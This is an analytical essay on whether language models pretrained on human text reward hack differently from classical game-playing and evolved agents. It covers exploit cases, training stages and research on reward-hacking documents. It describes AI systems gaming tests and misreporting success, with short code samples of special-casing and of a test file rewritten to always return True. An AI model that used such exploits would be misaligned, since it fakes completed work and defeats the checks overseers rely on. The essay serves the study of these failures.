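# Does pretraining on human data make classical reward exploits a poor guide to language models?

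## Classical exploits and how language models are trained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, based on the result. A training algorithm then changes the program so that it does more of whatever earned a high reward. Designers pick a reward to stand for some goal, such as finishing a race or repairing faulty software, but the reward rarely matches the goal in every case. Where they differ, the program can learn to earn a high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and they call a particular way of doing it an exploit or loophole.

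The classical examples of reward exploits come from agents that played video games and from programs that researchers bred by simulated evolution. Many of these systems started from random behaviour and learned without human examples. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to predict a vast amount of mostly human-written text, and apply a reward only afterwards. One argument is that the old exploits are therefore a poor guide to language models, because a model that begins near human behaviour will seldom come across a strange loophole.

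### Two exploits in video games

The most famous case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat race in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route, with no direct credit for progress around the course. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The trained boat circled in an isolated lagoon instead of finishing the race, timing each lap to hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way down the track. Its score averaged about 20 percent above that of human players, and according to OpenAI nobody could have scored as much by completing the course in the normal way. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since its task was to maximize the score and circling did that better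 than finishing the race.

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced the software used for these experiments, describes the standard training procedure of the time. Researchers initialised an agent from scratch and let it act at random through tens of millions of trials, while training reinforced any actions that happened to precede a reward. For many games the reward was the on-screen score, which a small image-recognition network read off the display. We can infer from this procedure how the boat found the lagoon. A boat that steers at random occasionally hits a target, and the steering that led to the hit becomes more likely. If targets keep reappearing in one spot, the boat is rewarded for staying there, and the score gives it no incentive to head for the finish line.

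That is a reconstruction, because OpenAI's post on the boat doesn't describe how the agent started out. OpenAI also reported good results from behavioural cloning, in which an agent first learns to imitate recordings of human play and only then trains on the score. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director and a co-author of the post on the boat, wrote in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games* that the company seeded its Universe agents with examples of good play, and he listed no exceptions. He explained that a random agent may never reach its first reward in a game that demands a long series of correct moves.

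CoastRunners has targets all along the route, so its agent had less need of such help. The post on the boat also proposes learning from human demonstrations as a remedy, because the great majority of people would try to complete the course. That would be an odd remedy to suggest for an agent that had already started from human play. The agent probably had a random start, but the case is not strong evidence on this point. If OpenAI did start the agent from human play, the episode counts against the argument from human data, because training on the score would have removed the human habit of trying to complete the course.

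The Atari game Q\*bert is a better example of a search that certainly began from nothing. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested how well a very simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s could play Atari games. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the Q\*bert case among 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with evolving programs.

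Their player was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It took in the screen image and chose joystick movements. The researchers drew the starting weights at random. In each round the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added a different dose of random noise to the weights of each copy, and had each one play the game once. It then ranked the copies by score, discarded all but the best 50, and moved the network towards those:

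new weights = old weights + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the noise that produced the best copy, ε₂ the noise that produced the second best, and so on. The factors w₁, w₂, … are fixed and favour the higher ranks, and σ sets the size of the noise. The search is guided only by the game score, which it uses only to rank the copies, and it uses no human play.

In Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level. One evolved network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly 1 million within the time limit, compared with a previous best of around 24,000. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

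The exploit was unreliable. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues replayed the same network 30 times with small differences in the opening moments, 22 games ended in a low score. Their three training runs on Q\*bert finished with averages of roughly 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points, so whether the bug turned up in a run at all depended a good deal on luck.

The same experiment also produced a less exotic trick. An agent stopped working on the level and repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge, because each kill earned enough points to regain the lost life. This one exploited a bug that people already knew about. In other games the search got stuck. In most Seaquest runs, it never got past sending the submarine to the sea floor and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out. A search that learns from scratch starts from a random network, tries networks similar to the current one,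 and moves to whatever scores better, so it does not try everything.

### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Training usually has four stages, though developers vary and mix them.

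Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers sample passages from a huge collection of web pages, books and program code. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. At this stage the model does not train on text it generates, and there is no reward.

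Pretraining nevertheless gives a model a disposition to behave in certain ways. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* stresses that this is unusual, because seeing that the next letter is "a" directly produces a tendency to output "a" in the same context. By contrast, people who watch somebody else act imitate them only if they have some motive to do so. A model's human prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible behaviours because of the human data it learned from.

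A freshly pretrained model continues text, so when given a question it may well produce a list of further questions instead of an answer. Instruction tuning corrects this with a much smaller collection of requests paired with good responses, which people write or developers select from the output of other models. As in pretraining, the sample is a finished text, the score is the probability that the model gives to it, and the weights change in the same way. OpenAI used essentially the same method on recordings of people playing games and called it behavioural cloning.

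Reinforcement learning from human preferences brings in the model's own output. The technique took shape outside language. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), notes from a talk with one of the researchers involved, describes an early version in which people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, so that the system needed to consult people only where its predictions were most uncertain. With language models, people compare two responses to the same request. Developers then fit a reward model that gives each response a number r, typically so that

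probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

After that, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring responses and lowers it for the rest. Each complete response is called a rollout. The base policy is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for giving outputs different probabilities than the base policy does.

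Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards keeps the rollouts and the update but replaces the judge with a program. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one. In coding, it runs unit tests, which are short programs that call the submitted code on chosen inputs and check for the expected results. The rollout may be a single answer or a long session in which the model reads files, runs commands and edits a whole project.

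Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them pass, so the average reward is 0.25. One common rule subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, which gives each passing attempt 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failing attempt −0.25. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens of the two passing attempts more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the other six less probable. A passing attempt receives 0.75 whether it passes because the code is right or for some other reason.

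### Three definitions in code

Reward hacking in program repair is older than language models. GenProg is a system that mends faulty software by evolution: it makes variants of a program and breeds from those that pass the most tests. Lehman and colleagues recount how researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests measured whether the output was in order. In Python, the check and the "repair" would look like this:

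```python
def check(output):                  # the score
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(output, output[1:]))

def sort_numbers(numbers):          # the exploit
    return []
```

An empty list contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order, so it passes every time.

Special-casing means writing code that returns the expected answer for the test inputs only. If the tests for a median function consist of the two calls below, this version passes both and computes nothing:

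```python
# tests: median([3, 1, 2]) == 2 and median([5, 9]) == 7
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if numbers == [5, 9]:
        return 7
```

Evolution has produced something similar. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in an isolated environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying whenever those inputs appeared.

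Check tampering means changing, disabling or deceiving the program that grades the work. The essay on the "era of experience" gives the plainest form, in which an agent replaces the unit tests themselves:

```python
# tests.py, after the agent's edit
def run_tests():
    return True
```

GenProg found an exploit by accident. In one experiment, the score measured how far a program's output differed from a correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores though they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the stored files, and without those files the test function gave full marks to that program and all its peers.

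Coding tasks allow many more exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems that the group built with 26 types of exploit.

### Random start or imperfect score

GenProg is an older system, but like the newer ones it started from human work rather than noise. It was given programs that people had written, and it still deleted the answer files. Its evolutionary search changed those programs at random, without being guided by a human sense of which edit to try next.

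The score explains part of every case above. The lagoon gave more points than the race and the empty list passed the test, and both would be true for any learner, whatever its history. The starting point and the source of variation affect which behaviours occur and therefore get scored. In Q\*bert, the variation was noise on the weights, which did not favour moves that a person would consider. A language model's rollouts are sampled from its own probabilities, which human text has already shaped.

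It is harder to say where the oddity of the result comes from. People would be unlikely to think of the exploit with the blinking platforms. But luring the enemy off the edge was already a known trick, and a person who cared only about points might well have settled in the lagoon.

Some features of the classical cases may have come from learning from scratch, and others from optimizing an imperfect score. If exploits were common mainly because the search began at random, pretraining should have made them rare. If they were common mainly because the score was imperfect, a language model that is optimized enough should still find exploits, and pretraining would mainly affect which ones it finds and how soon.

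## The claim that human data keeps the search near intended behaviour

The argument that human data protects against strange exploits is older than ChatGPT. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022), the AI safety researcher Sam Marks made this argument about agents that learn to play games from recordings of people. He wasn't very confident in it, and described his reasons as somewhere between sketches of arguments and attempts to justify an intuition, but he thought it likely enough to be worth testing.

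### Agents that vary what people do

Marks begins by comparing two ways to make a picture of a cat. The first is to take a classifier, a program that rates how cat-like an image is, and adjust the pixels until the rating is as high as possible. This produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. The second is to ask for an image with the caption "cat" from a generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data and so will produce a normal-looking cat. Marks wanted agents that treat a score as the generative model treats the caption, by behaving normally and also scoring well.

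Marks's main example is the decision transformer. Developers turn recorded games into sequences of tokens that represent screens, moves and rewards. They then train the type of network used in language models to predict the moves. Without further instruction, the network plays like a typical person in the recordings. If the developers condition it on a high score, it plays like the people who got high scores. But it can't do much better than the best of them, so Marks turned to an online version, in which the trained agent plays new games that are added to its training data.

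Suppose the score doesn't depend on whether vases get broken, and the people in the recordings never knock one over because they know nobody likes broken vases. An agent that learns from scratch has no reason to avoid the vases, but an agent trained on the recordings will rarely knock one over, whatever the score rewards, because it gives a very low probability to actions unlike those in its data. Marks applied the same reasoning to reward hacking.

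Once the agent generates its own games, new behaviour will appear. Marks expected the agent to explore more predictably than other agents, by "trying variations on human-like behavior". He also expected a new behaviour to take a long time to become common, which would give people a chance to intervene. He added that the point about exploration might hold for other methods that pretrain on human demonstrations, which would include language models.

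But language models are usually trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which is close to a method Marks rejected. He considered taking an agent that had learned from human play and fine-tuning it with standard reinforcement learning to maximize the score. He wrote that this would raise the agent's performance but "probably ruin" the safety advantages. By his own account, then, his point about exploration may carry over to language models, but his hope that new behaviour would arrive slowly applied to the gentler method he recommended.

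The difference in gentleness can be large. Suppose an agent has a record of 10,000 games, one of which stumbled on an exploit worth 10 points while the others earned about 0. Marks's preferred agent, a quantilizer, imitates games from the top few percent. If it imitates the top 5 percent, that is 500 games including the one with the exploit, so it uses the exploit about once in 500 games. Another agent weights each possible course of play by its reward:

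new probability ∝ old probability × e^reward

Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the single exploit outweighs the other 9,999 games together, and this agent uses it about 69 percent of the time. Marks was more nervous about this option, because a high enough reward can make an action probable even if it was very rare in the human data. He also showed that the formula gives exactly the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty. A KL penalty therefore discourages rare behaviour, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

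### Objections from the comments

One commenter on Marks's post objected that an agent trained by imitation may behave badly in situations that people avoid. People stay away from the vase, so the recordings contain no examples of what to do right beside it, and if a small slip takes the agent there, it may act wildly. Marks agreed that this remained a problem and had already listed it among his caveats. As weak evidence against the concern, he cited the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model GPT-3, which still produced normal-looking output when people gave them gibberish.

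The commenter also denied that models explore like humans by default. The online decision transformer explores because its training requires some randomness in its choices, which the commenter likened to trembling hands. A person explores by making a guess and trying something specific to test it. Internet text contains plenty of this kind of exploration, because people ask questions, criticise each other and think out loud. The commenter left open whether larger models would learn to explore this way.

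Marks conceded that nothing guarantees human-like exploration. His intuition, which he called "possibly dumb", was that a competent agent would stray mainly because it slightly misunderstood the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the agent might misjudge the angles a little, and it would look to an observer like a person with slightly mistaken beliefs.

Language models that reason in words before they act seem to explore more like the commenter's person with a guess than like an agent that tries actions at random. That makes their exploration more human, but it may not make them safer. A programmer who wants to pass a test without doing the work reads the test rather than pressing keys at random. The commenter also pointed out that an agent with a good command of language doesn't have to find an exploit by accident, because someone can tell it about one. The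 exploit could be a hidden room in the Atari game Adventure or, more harmfully, a security hole in widely used software.

The sharpest disagreement was over how quickly the agent would adopt an exploit. The commenter argued that one success might be enough to change the agent's behaviour completely, because it learns how its environment works. A mouse that understands the layout of a maze needs to find the food in a new place only once. Marks replied that the agent imitates past games that earned the reward it is asked for, rather than planning for the highest reward. In the example of 10,000 games, an agent that always used the exploit would be wrong about 499 of the top 500, so a training step on those games wouldn't produce such an agent. The exploit would become slightly more likely and then spread.

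Marks seems right about a single update, but the effect compounds over repeated updates. If each round of 10,000 new games replaces the last, and the agent imitates the top 500 perfectly, the exploit's share of play goes from 0.2 percent to 4 percent, then to 80 percent, and reaches 100 percent in the fourth round. Marks suggested always drawing half of the training record from the original human games. In this idealised case, that reduces the growth from twentyfold to tenfold per round, but the exploit still takes over in the fourth. A real agent would keep old games for longer and imitate them less exactly, so the change would take more rounds, and whether people had time to intervene would depend on how often they checked the agent's play.

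Another commenter pointed out that a long series of actions can be strange even if each action is one a person might take. For example, programmers open test files, edit settings and rerun tests every day, and a coding agent can combine these steps to tamper with the checks on its work.

Marks himself had raised a similar worry, that reward hacking may not be very different from good behaviour, in the sense that only a small change in probabilities separates them. Special-casing is an example, because it takes only a few lines of ordinary code.

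To settle some of this, Marks proposed an experiment with the Q\*bert bug. Researchers would train an agent on human play, let it continue training online, and see whether it found the bug and how quickly it began using it. He wanted to know whether such agents are less likely to find strategies that require many changes at once. A commenter suggested planting exploits in NetHack, a dungeon game that people play at length, and checking whether an agent first trained to imitate human players would find and use them.

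### Rewarding what the text suggests

One version of the argument, from online forums, applies directly to language models. During reinforcement learning, a language model still mostly takes actions that its text prediction makes likely. The actions that earn a reward will therefore come from plausible text rather than random movement, and training can only strengthen actions that occur. On this view, reinforcement learning largely selects which kind of person the model imitates. Its behaviour in a new situation then depends more on what such a person would do than on the details of the reward.

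This explains why a language model is unlikely to discover anything through random movements, as the boat in CoastRunners may have done. The forum argument was nevertheless part of a case for worrying about reward hacking. People have written a great deal about AI systems that seize control of their own reward, so a pretrained model can output, without any exploration, the claim that pressing the reward button brings more reward than doing what people want. If the model treats its situation as one of those described in its training data, plausible text may include pressing the button. Pressing it brings reward, so training makes the action more likely.

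The forum argument requires only that the model sometimes produces text in which the exploit happens. The model doesn't have to care about reward at the start, so the argument holds even if knowing about a reward differs from pursuing it. People, for example, know that their brains have reward centres, and most of them care about other things. Pretraining on human data is a reason to expect few meaningless moves, but not a reason to expect few of the exploits that people have described.

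### Pope and Belrose on control by optimization

In late 2023, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published *AI is easy to control*, one of the best-known optimistic essays on AI risk. They put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1 percent. They base their case on something other than the argument from human data, though the essay could easily be cited in support of that argument.

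*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes the pair's main reasons for that claim. Developers control everything an AI system takes in, and they can rerun an experiment as often as they like with the system's memory reset. They can also adjust the network's weights directly, which nobody can do with a human brain. Pope and Belrose argue that if a system secretly planned to kill people, training would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and put it to better use. They call AI systems "white boxes" for this reason. Pope explained in one of the *quick takes on ai is easy to control* that the phrase refers to the method of optimization, which gives better control even if nobody understands the network's inner workings.

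Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay if future AI is trained very differently from language models. Belrose refused, writing in a comment under Byrnes's post that their arguments don't depend on AI being anything like a language model. She wrote that they hold in a wide range of cases, as long as developers align the system by optimizing its weights directly. Her case would therefore stand even if pretraining on human text turned out to give little protection.

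Direct control over the weights doesn't remove the problem of exploits either. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, can suppress an exploit that the developers have noticed and penalized, but it will reinforce any behaviour that earns a high reward, including other exploits.

Marks made much the same objection in another comment there. He wrote that "good priors won't save us" if training systematically rewards looking good to evaluators over being good. He allowed that developers might avoid this by stopping training before the model learns to deceive its evaluators, but he wanted a stronger argument that the model would be good enough by then. He also expected the problem to appear suddenly as models scale up, because training can reward a trick only once the pretrained model is capable enough to carry it out well.

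This comment and the vase example are compatible, although they seem to conflict. In the vase example, the human data protects the vase whatever the score is, as long as the agent imitates people and uses the score only to decide which of them to imitate. The comment is about a model that developers optimize against a faulty reward for a long time.

### Byrnes on what reinforcement learning adds

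Byrnes is far more pessimistic about AI than Pope and Belrose, but he still gives human data a lot of credit. In his essay on the "era of experience", he argues that pretraining turns an observation directly into a tendency to act. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he asks why a language model produces a particular step of a skilful plan. He attributes "99%" of the answer to the fact that people would produce that step in similar circumstances, and the remaining 1 percent to later training.

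He illustrates this with the chance that a model gives a correct answer when asked for a difficult proof. The numbers are guesses:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from preferences | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards | 30% |

Raising the chance of a right answer from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1 percent takes about 156 doublings, and raising it from there to 30 percent takes about 8. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 95 percent of the doublings, even though the final stages turn a model that almost always fails into one that is often right.

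The same numbers can apply to an exploit. No training run will ever sample an exploit that pretraining leaves at a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, but if pretraining leaves it at 0.1 percent, the same probability the proof had, 8 doublings will make it common. Byrnes's calculation is a good reason to think that human data determines which behaviours reinforcement learning can reach, but not that reinforcement learning will avoid the undesirable ones among them.

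Byrnes therefore describes later training as favouring some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others rather than building new ones. Training on human preferences uses far less computing power than pretraining, and developers set it up to keep the model from changing much. Training on verifiable rewards uses more, but he believes most of that computing power goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing weights. He warns that his rule of thumb may fail if developers scale up this kind of training enough.

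He also warns that a model may extend what it has learned in ways that no person would, and cites the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users. He adds that the training text isn't a faithful record of human conduct, since much of it is fiction or data dumps.

He worries more about the direction in which further training changes a model. He argues that much of a pretrained model's behaviour is decent, because decent behaviour in human text is usually sincere, and that much of the rest is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human preferences mostly removes the grumpy and incoherent behaviour. Training on verifiable rewards then selects for success by any means, and he expects callous and deceptive behaviour to increasingly replace the rest.

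His evidence for this last step was thin. He cited reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones, and he noted that early training tasks had bugs which let models succeed by cheating. Byrnes expects developers to fix such bugs. He compares the trade-off between competence and good behaviour to an exchange rate, which he thinks developers can improve, but he doesn't know whether they can increase competence without making behaviour any worse. In the essay on the "era of experience" he says that the share of a model's abilities that comes from reinforcement learning on performance is small but increasing, and that the same is true of the amount of "sociopathic behavior" that people observe.

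Better test environments might explain a fall in cheating. If cheating falls when developers repair faulty tasks, even as they use more reinforcement learning, then flawed rewards caused more of the cheating than distance from human text did. Byrnes's account predicts that some cheating will remain after the repairs.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with a different kind of AI, one that would learn all its behaviour from reward and none from imitation. He expects the old problem of specification gaming to return in full there, because the reward would be program code, applied exactly as written. Language models already train on rewards of this kind, such as unit tests. On Byrnes's account, they differ because they start from human behaviour and the optimization applied to them isn't very strong. He accepts that strong optimization leads to abnormal outputs even when the reward is a model of human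 preferences. His example, which he gives to an imaginary opponent, is a model that prints "bean" over and over.

### Four claims to test

These arguments contain at least four claims about what human data does, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The vase example supports the claim that human data makes models unlikely to use exploits, even ones they have learned. A model may have learned how to cheat and still rarely do so, because the people in its data rarely cheat. The claim would be doubtful if a model often cheated before it had received any reward for cheating, without a prompt that invited it to. High rates of cheating after reinforcement learning wouldn't be enough to refute the claim, since the reward may have overcome an initial tendency not to cheat.

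Human data might also make exploits so hard to find that they never occur in the rollouts, in which case training can't reinforce them. It would count against this if an exploit too rare in the base policy to show up in ordinary sampling were found and became common during a training run of normal length. An experiment in which researchers tell the model about the exploit beforehand doesn't test this, because the model doesn't have to find it.

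Reluctance and rarity protect against different exploits. Programmers know that a test function which always returns True will pass, so a model can learn the trick from their code, and only reluctance can keep it from using the trick. Human data contains no disapproval of an unknown bug like the one in Q\*bert, so an agent trained on human play would avoid it only because it is unlikely to stumble on the necessary moves. Training on more text about cheating may make a model more reluctant to use a trick but also more likely to find it, if the text that condemns the trick also explains how it works.

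A further claim is that training can't move the model far from where it started. A hack rate that rose from near zero in the base policy to most attempts after training would be evidence against this, especially with a KL penalty in place. Even a small measured divergence wouldn't show that the model is safe. As Marks warned, good behaviour and reward hacking may lie close together, so a model can stay near its base policy by this measure and still change from solving problems to faking solutions.

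Finally, the exploits that language models find might all be human ones, the kind of cheating that a lazy student or a dishonest contractor would think of. A string of nonsense that a trained grading model rates highly would be evidence against this. Deleting a test file would not be, however much damage it did, because a person could easily think of it. Most exploits look obvious once explained, so a fair test would show competent programmers the task and the grading code in advance, ask them to list every way to cheat, and then check whether the model's exploit is on the list.

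This last claim could be true even if the other three are false. Language models would then exploit faulty rewards about as readily as the classical agents did, but in ways that people recognise.

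## Cheating that the human data already contains

A model that behaves much as people do will sometimes cheat, because people do. Programmers hard-code an answer to get a demo working, or switch off a failing test before a deadline. Teachers drill pupils on last year's exam questions. Volkswagen sold millions of cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test ran, a form of special-casing. People have written about all of this in tutorials, confessions, news reports and court filings, and much of that text is available for pretraining.

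### Human behaviour and intended behaviour

Acting like people is different from doing what a designer wants. The two overlap for most requests, since most people who reply to a question are trying to answer it. Exploiting the Q\*bert bug is far from both. But replacing a test function with one that always returns True is familiar human behaviour, and it defeats the purpose of the test. A model can also do what the designer wants in a way no person would, such as by writing a correct but very odd program. A method that only kept a model close to human behaviour would discourage the odd program and allow the fake test.

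A pretrained model doesn't imitate an average person either. It predicts how one particular text continues, so its chance of cheating depends on who might plausibly be writing that text:

probability of cheating = sum over kinds of writer of (share of that kind in this context × how often that kind cheats)

Suppose careful programmers never cheat and corner-cutters cheat half the time. If corner-cutters are 2 percent of the plausible writers in an ordinary context, the model cheats in 1 percent of its attempts. A prompt that describes an impossible deadline and a manager who reads only the test report might raise their share to 40 percent, and the model would then cheat in 20 percent of its attempts. The numbers are invented, but they show why a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate under pressure.

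*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives an example with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. A user asks for a guide to smartphone battery problems and adds that the rating will depend on the number of distinct solutions. The model lists 66 fixes, including "turn off battery-heavy widgets" twice, at numbers 37 and 40. It then adds a section on why the guide deserves a high score. This resembles the way students pad essays to reach a word count, but it can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because OpenAI had already trained the model with reinforcement learning.

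Human text also includes the stories about reward-seeking AI that the forum argument about the reward button draws on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) searched a large collection of web text for discussion of AI and for unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. Their deliberately broad filter flagged 9.3 percent of the data. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* raises the possibility that text about a named system, such as Claude or Grok, affects later models of that name more than text about AI in general does.

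### Documents about hacking that contain no hacks

An experiment at Anthropic used this kind of text, in documents that named Claude. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether documents that discuss a behaviour without demonstrating it can make a model more likely to behave that way. They describe the results as preliminary.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents in the style of ordinary pretraining text. The anti-hacking set states that Claude puts the user's intent first, that it never reward hacks, that Anthropic's training environments are secure, and that following the user's intent is the most efficient way to earn reward. The pro-hacking set reverses these four claims and adds three more that link reward maximization to hacking. Both sets use words related to reward hacking about equally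 often, so a difference in results should come from their claims rather than their topic.

Hu and colleagues continued the pretraining of several base models on either the anti-hacking set (92.3 million tokens) or the pro-hacking set (149.9 million), going through it three times. The models were a base version of Claude Haiku and a series of internal models labelled S to XL by size. Most of the change appeared within the first 59 million tokens, so the sets' unequal sizes probably matter little.

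The main test used requests that slightly encouraged a hack. In one, the model was asked for a list of likely political donors and told that only their number and wealth would count. Another model then judged whether the response gamed the request. The sample answers in the prompt contained no hacks.

| Model and measure | Before | After anti-hacking documents | After pro-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
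| XL, hack rate | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku, hack rate | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The pro-hacking documents nearly doubled the hack rate in both models and affected their written reasoning even more. Even the anti-hacking documents made the XL model reason about reward more often, probably because some of them discuss how best to maximize it. But pro-hacking documents didn't raise the hack rate of model L, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Anti-hacking documents didn't lower the hack rate of model S, which often gave incoherent answers anyway. Many of the criteria were loose. Under one, pretentious language in a description of a painting counted as a hack, so some of these hacks are closer to puffery than to cheating.

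Hu and colleagues also tested whether models would tamper with the code that graded them. They gave Haiku simple Python problems along with the grading code, whose comments explained that a submission could overwrite the test function. Before this test, the models had received only light reinforcement learning on the format of their answers. Haiku tried to overwrite the test function in 0.02 percent of cases without the documents, 0.01 percent after training on anti-hacking documents, and 0.09 percent after training on pro-hacking ones. Only the pro-hacking model ever succeeded, in 0.03 percent of cases.

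More realistic training removed most of this. Supervised training on sample conversations and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, applied separately, each reduced test overwriting to zero or to within the margin of error. On the main test, the pro-hacking models still hacked slightly more than the others, though some of the differences may be due to chance. The benefit of the anti-hacking documents survived reinforcement learning but not supervised training.

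A further experiment suggests that pro-hacking documents can still influence a model after their visible effects have faded. Supervised training had left the models reasoning very little about reward. Hu and colleagues then trained them in a toy environment that rewarded honest solutions and hacks alike. All the models hacked more afterwards, and those that had seen pro-hacking documents before the supervised training reasoned about reward far more often than the rest.

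These documents were concentrated at the very end of pretraining, at a much higher density than anywhere on the web. The experiment is good evidence that descriptions of AI conduct can change AI conduct, but it doesn't show how much ordinary web text does so.

### Changing the pretraining text

Tice and colleagues came closer to answering that question by training models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of synthetic stories and articles about AI systems. The AI systems behave well under temptation in the text added for one model and misbehave in the text added for the other.

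The researchers then presented each model with scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between a good and a bad action. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time and the filtered model 31 percent. Adding stories of misbehaving AI raised the rate to 51 percent, while adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent, a larger reduction than filtering achieved. On questions that no added document had been written to match, the good stories still reduced the rate from 40 to 6 percent, but the bad ones made no difference.

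A gap remained, at 34 percent against 9 percent, after further training on conversations and human-style preferences and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long coding task, and Tice and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents to midtrain a model similar in size to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Midtraining comes between pretraining and the later training stages, and uses the same kind of text as pretraining. The model then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but no safety training, which could have confounded the comparison.

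The documents still shifted answers to the multiple-choice questions in the expected direction, though less than in the smaller models. In tests where the model acted as an agent, models trained on good stories, bad stories or no stories did not differ significantly on average. These tests included coding problems with impossible requirements, such as a running time too short to achieve, which a model can pass only by cheating. On some measures, the model trained on stories about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on stories about well-behaved AI. OpenAI had no good explanation, but suggested that both sets of stories may make AI conduct more salient, so that the model learns good conduct more easily from later training.

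Text about AI misconduct is unlikely to be the main reason that reasoning models cheat on code. In OpenAI's experiment, additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents, though the documents were fictional scenarios about AI in general. Other text might have a larger effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' own intended rules and values. Two models given identical training afterwards could still end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents described.

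### Norms against cheating

Defenders of the argument from human data can reply that people also condemn cheating. Code reviewers reject hard-coded answers, universities publish rules on plagiarism, and nearly everything written about Volkswagen's emissions software treats it as a scandal. A model that learned about cheating from such text may also have learned the disapproval of it, and it can learn about an exploit without using it.

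The Python test supports this reply. Comments in the grading code described its weakness, yet Haiku without the added documents tried to exploit it only twice in 10,000 attempts. Haiku was a fairly weak model and may often have missed the point of the comments, so the figure calls for some caution. The much higher rate on the main test also suggests that reluctance depends on the kind of cheating. Exaggerating a donor list is common and only mildly frowned upon, but few people would defend overwriting the exam.

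EleutherAI's experiments provide some further support. The group applied reinforcement learning to its collection of hackable coding problems but couldn't produce a high hack rate in any run within its budget. The measured gap between scores on the flawed tests and the sound ones grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with errors that the flawed tests missed. Reluctance to cheat would explain these results, but so would a failure to find the exploits.

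Researchers have found that a model which learns to reward hack can also become deceptive or malicious in situations unrelated to its training, which they call emergent misalignment. This is better evidence that models have absorbed a norm against cheating. If hacking were just another coding technique to the model, learning it should not affect whether it would blackmail someone. But if the model associates hacking with bad character, training it to hack may also push it towards other traits of that character.

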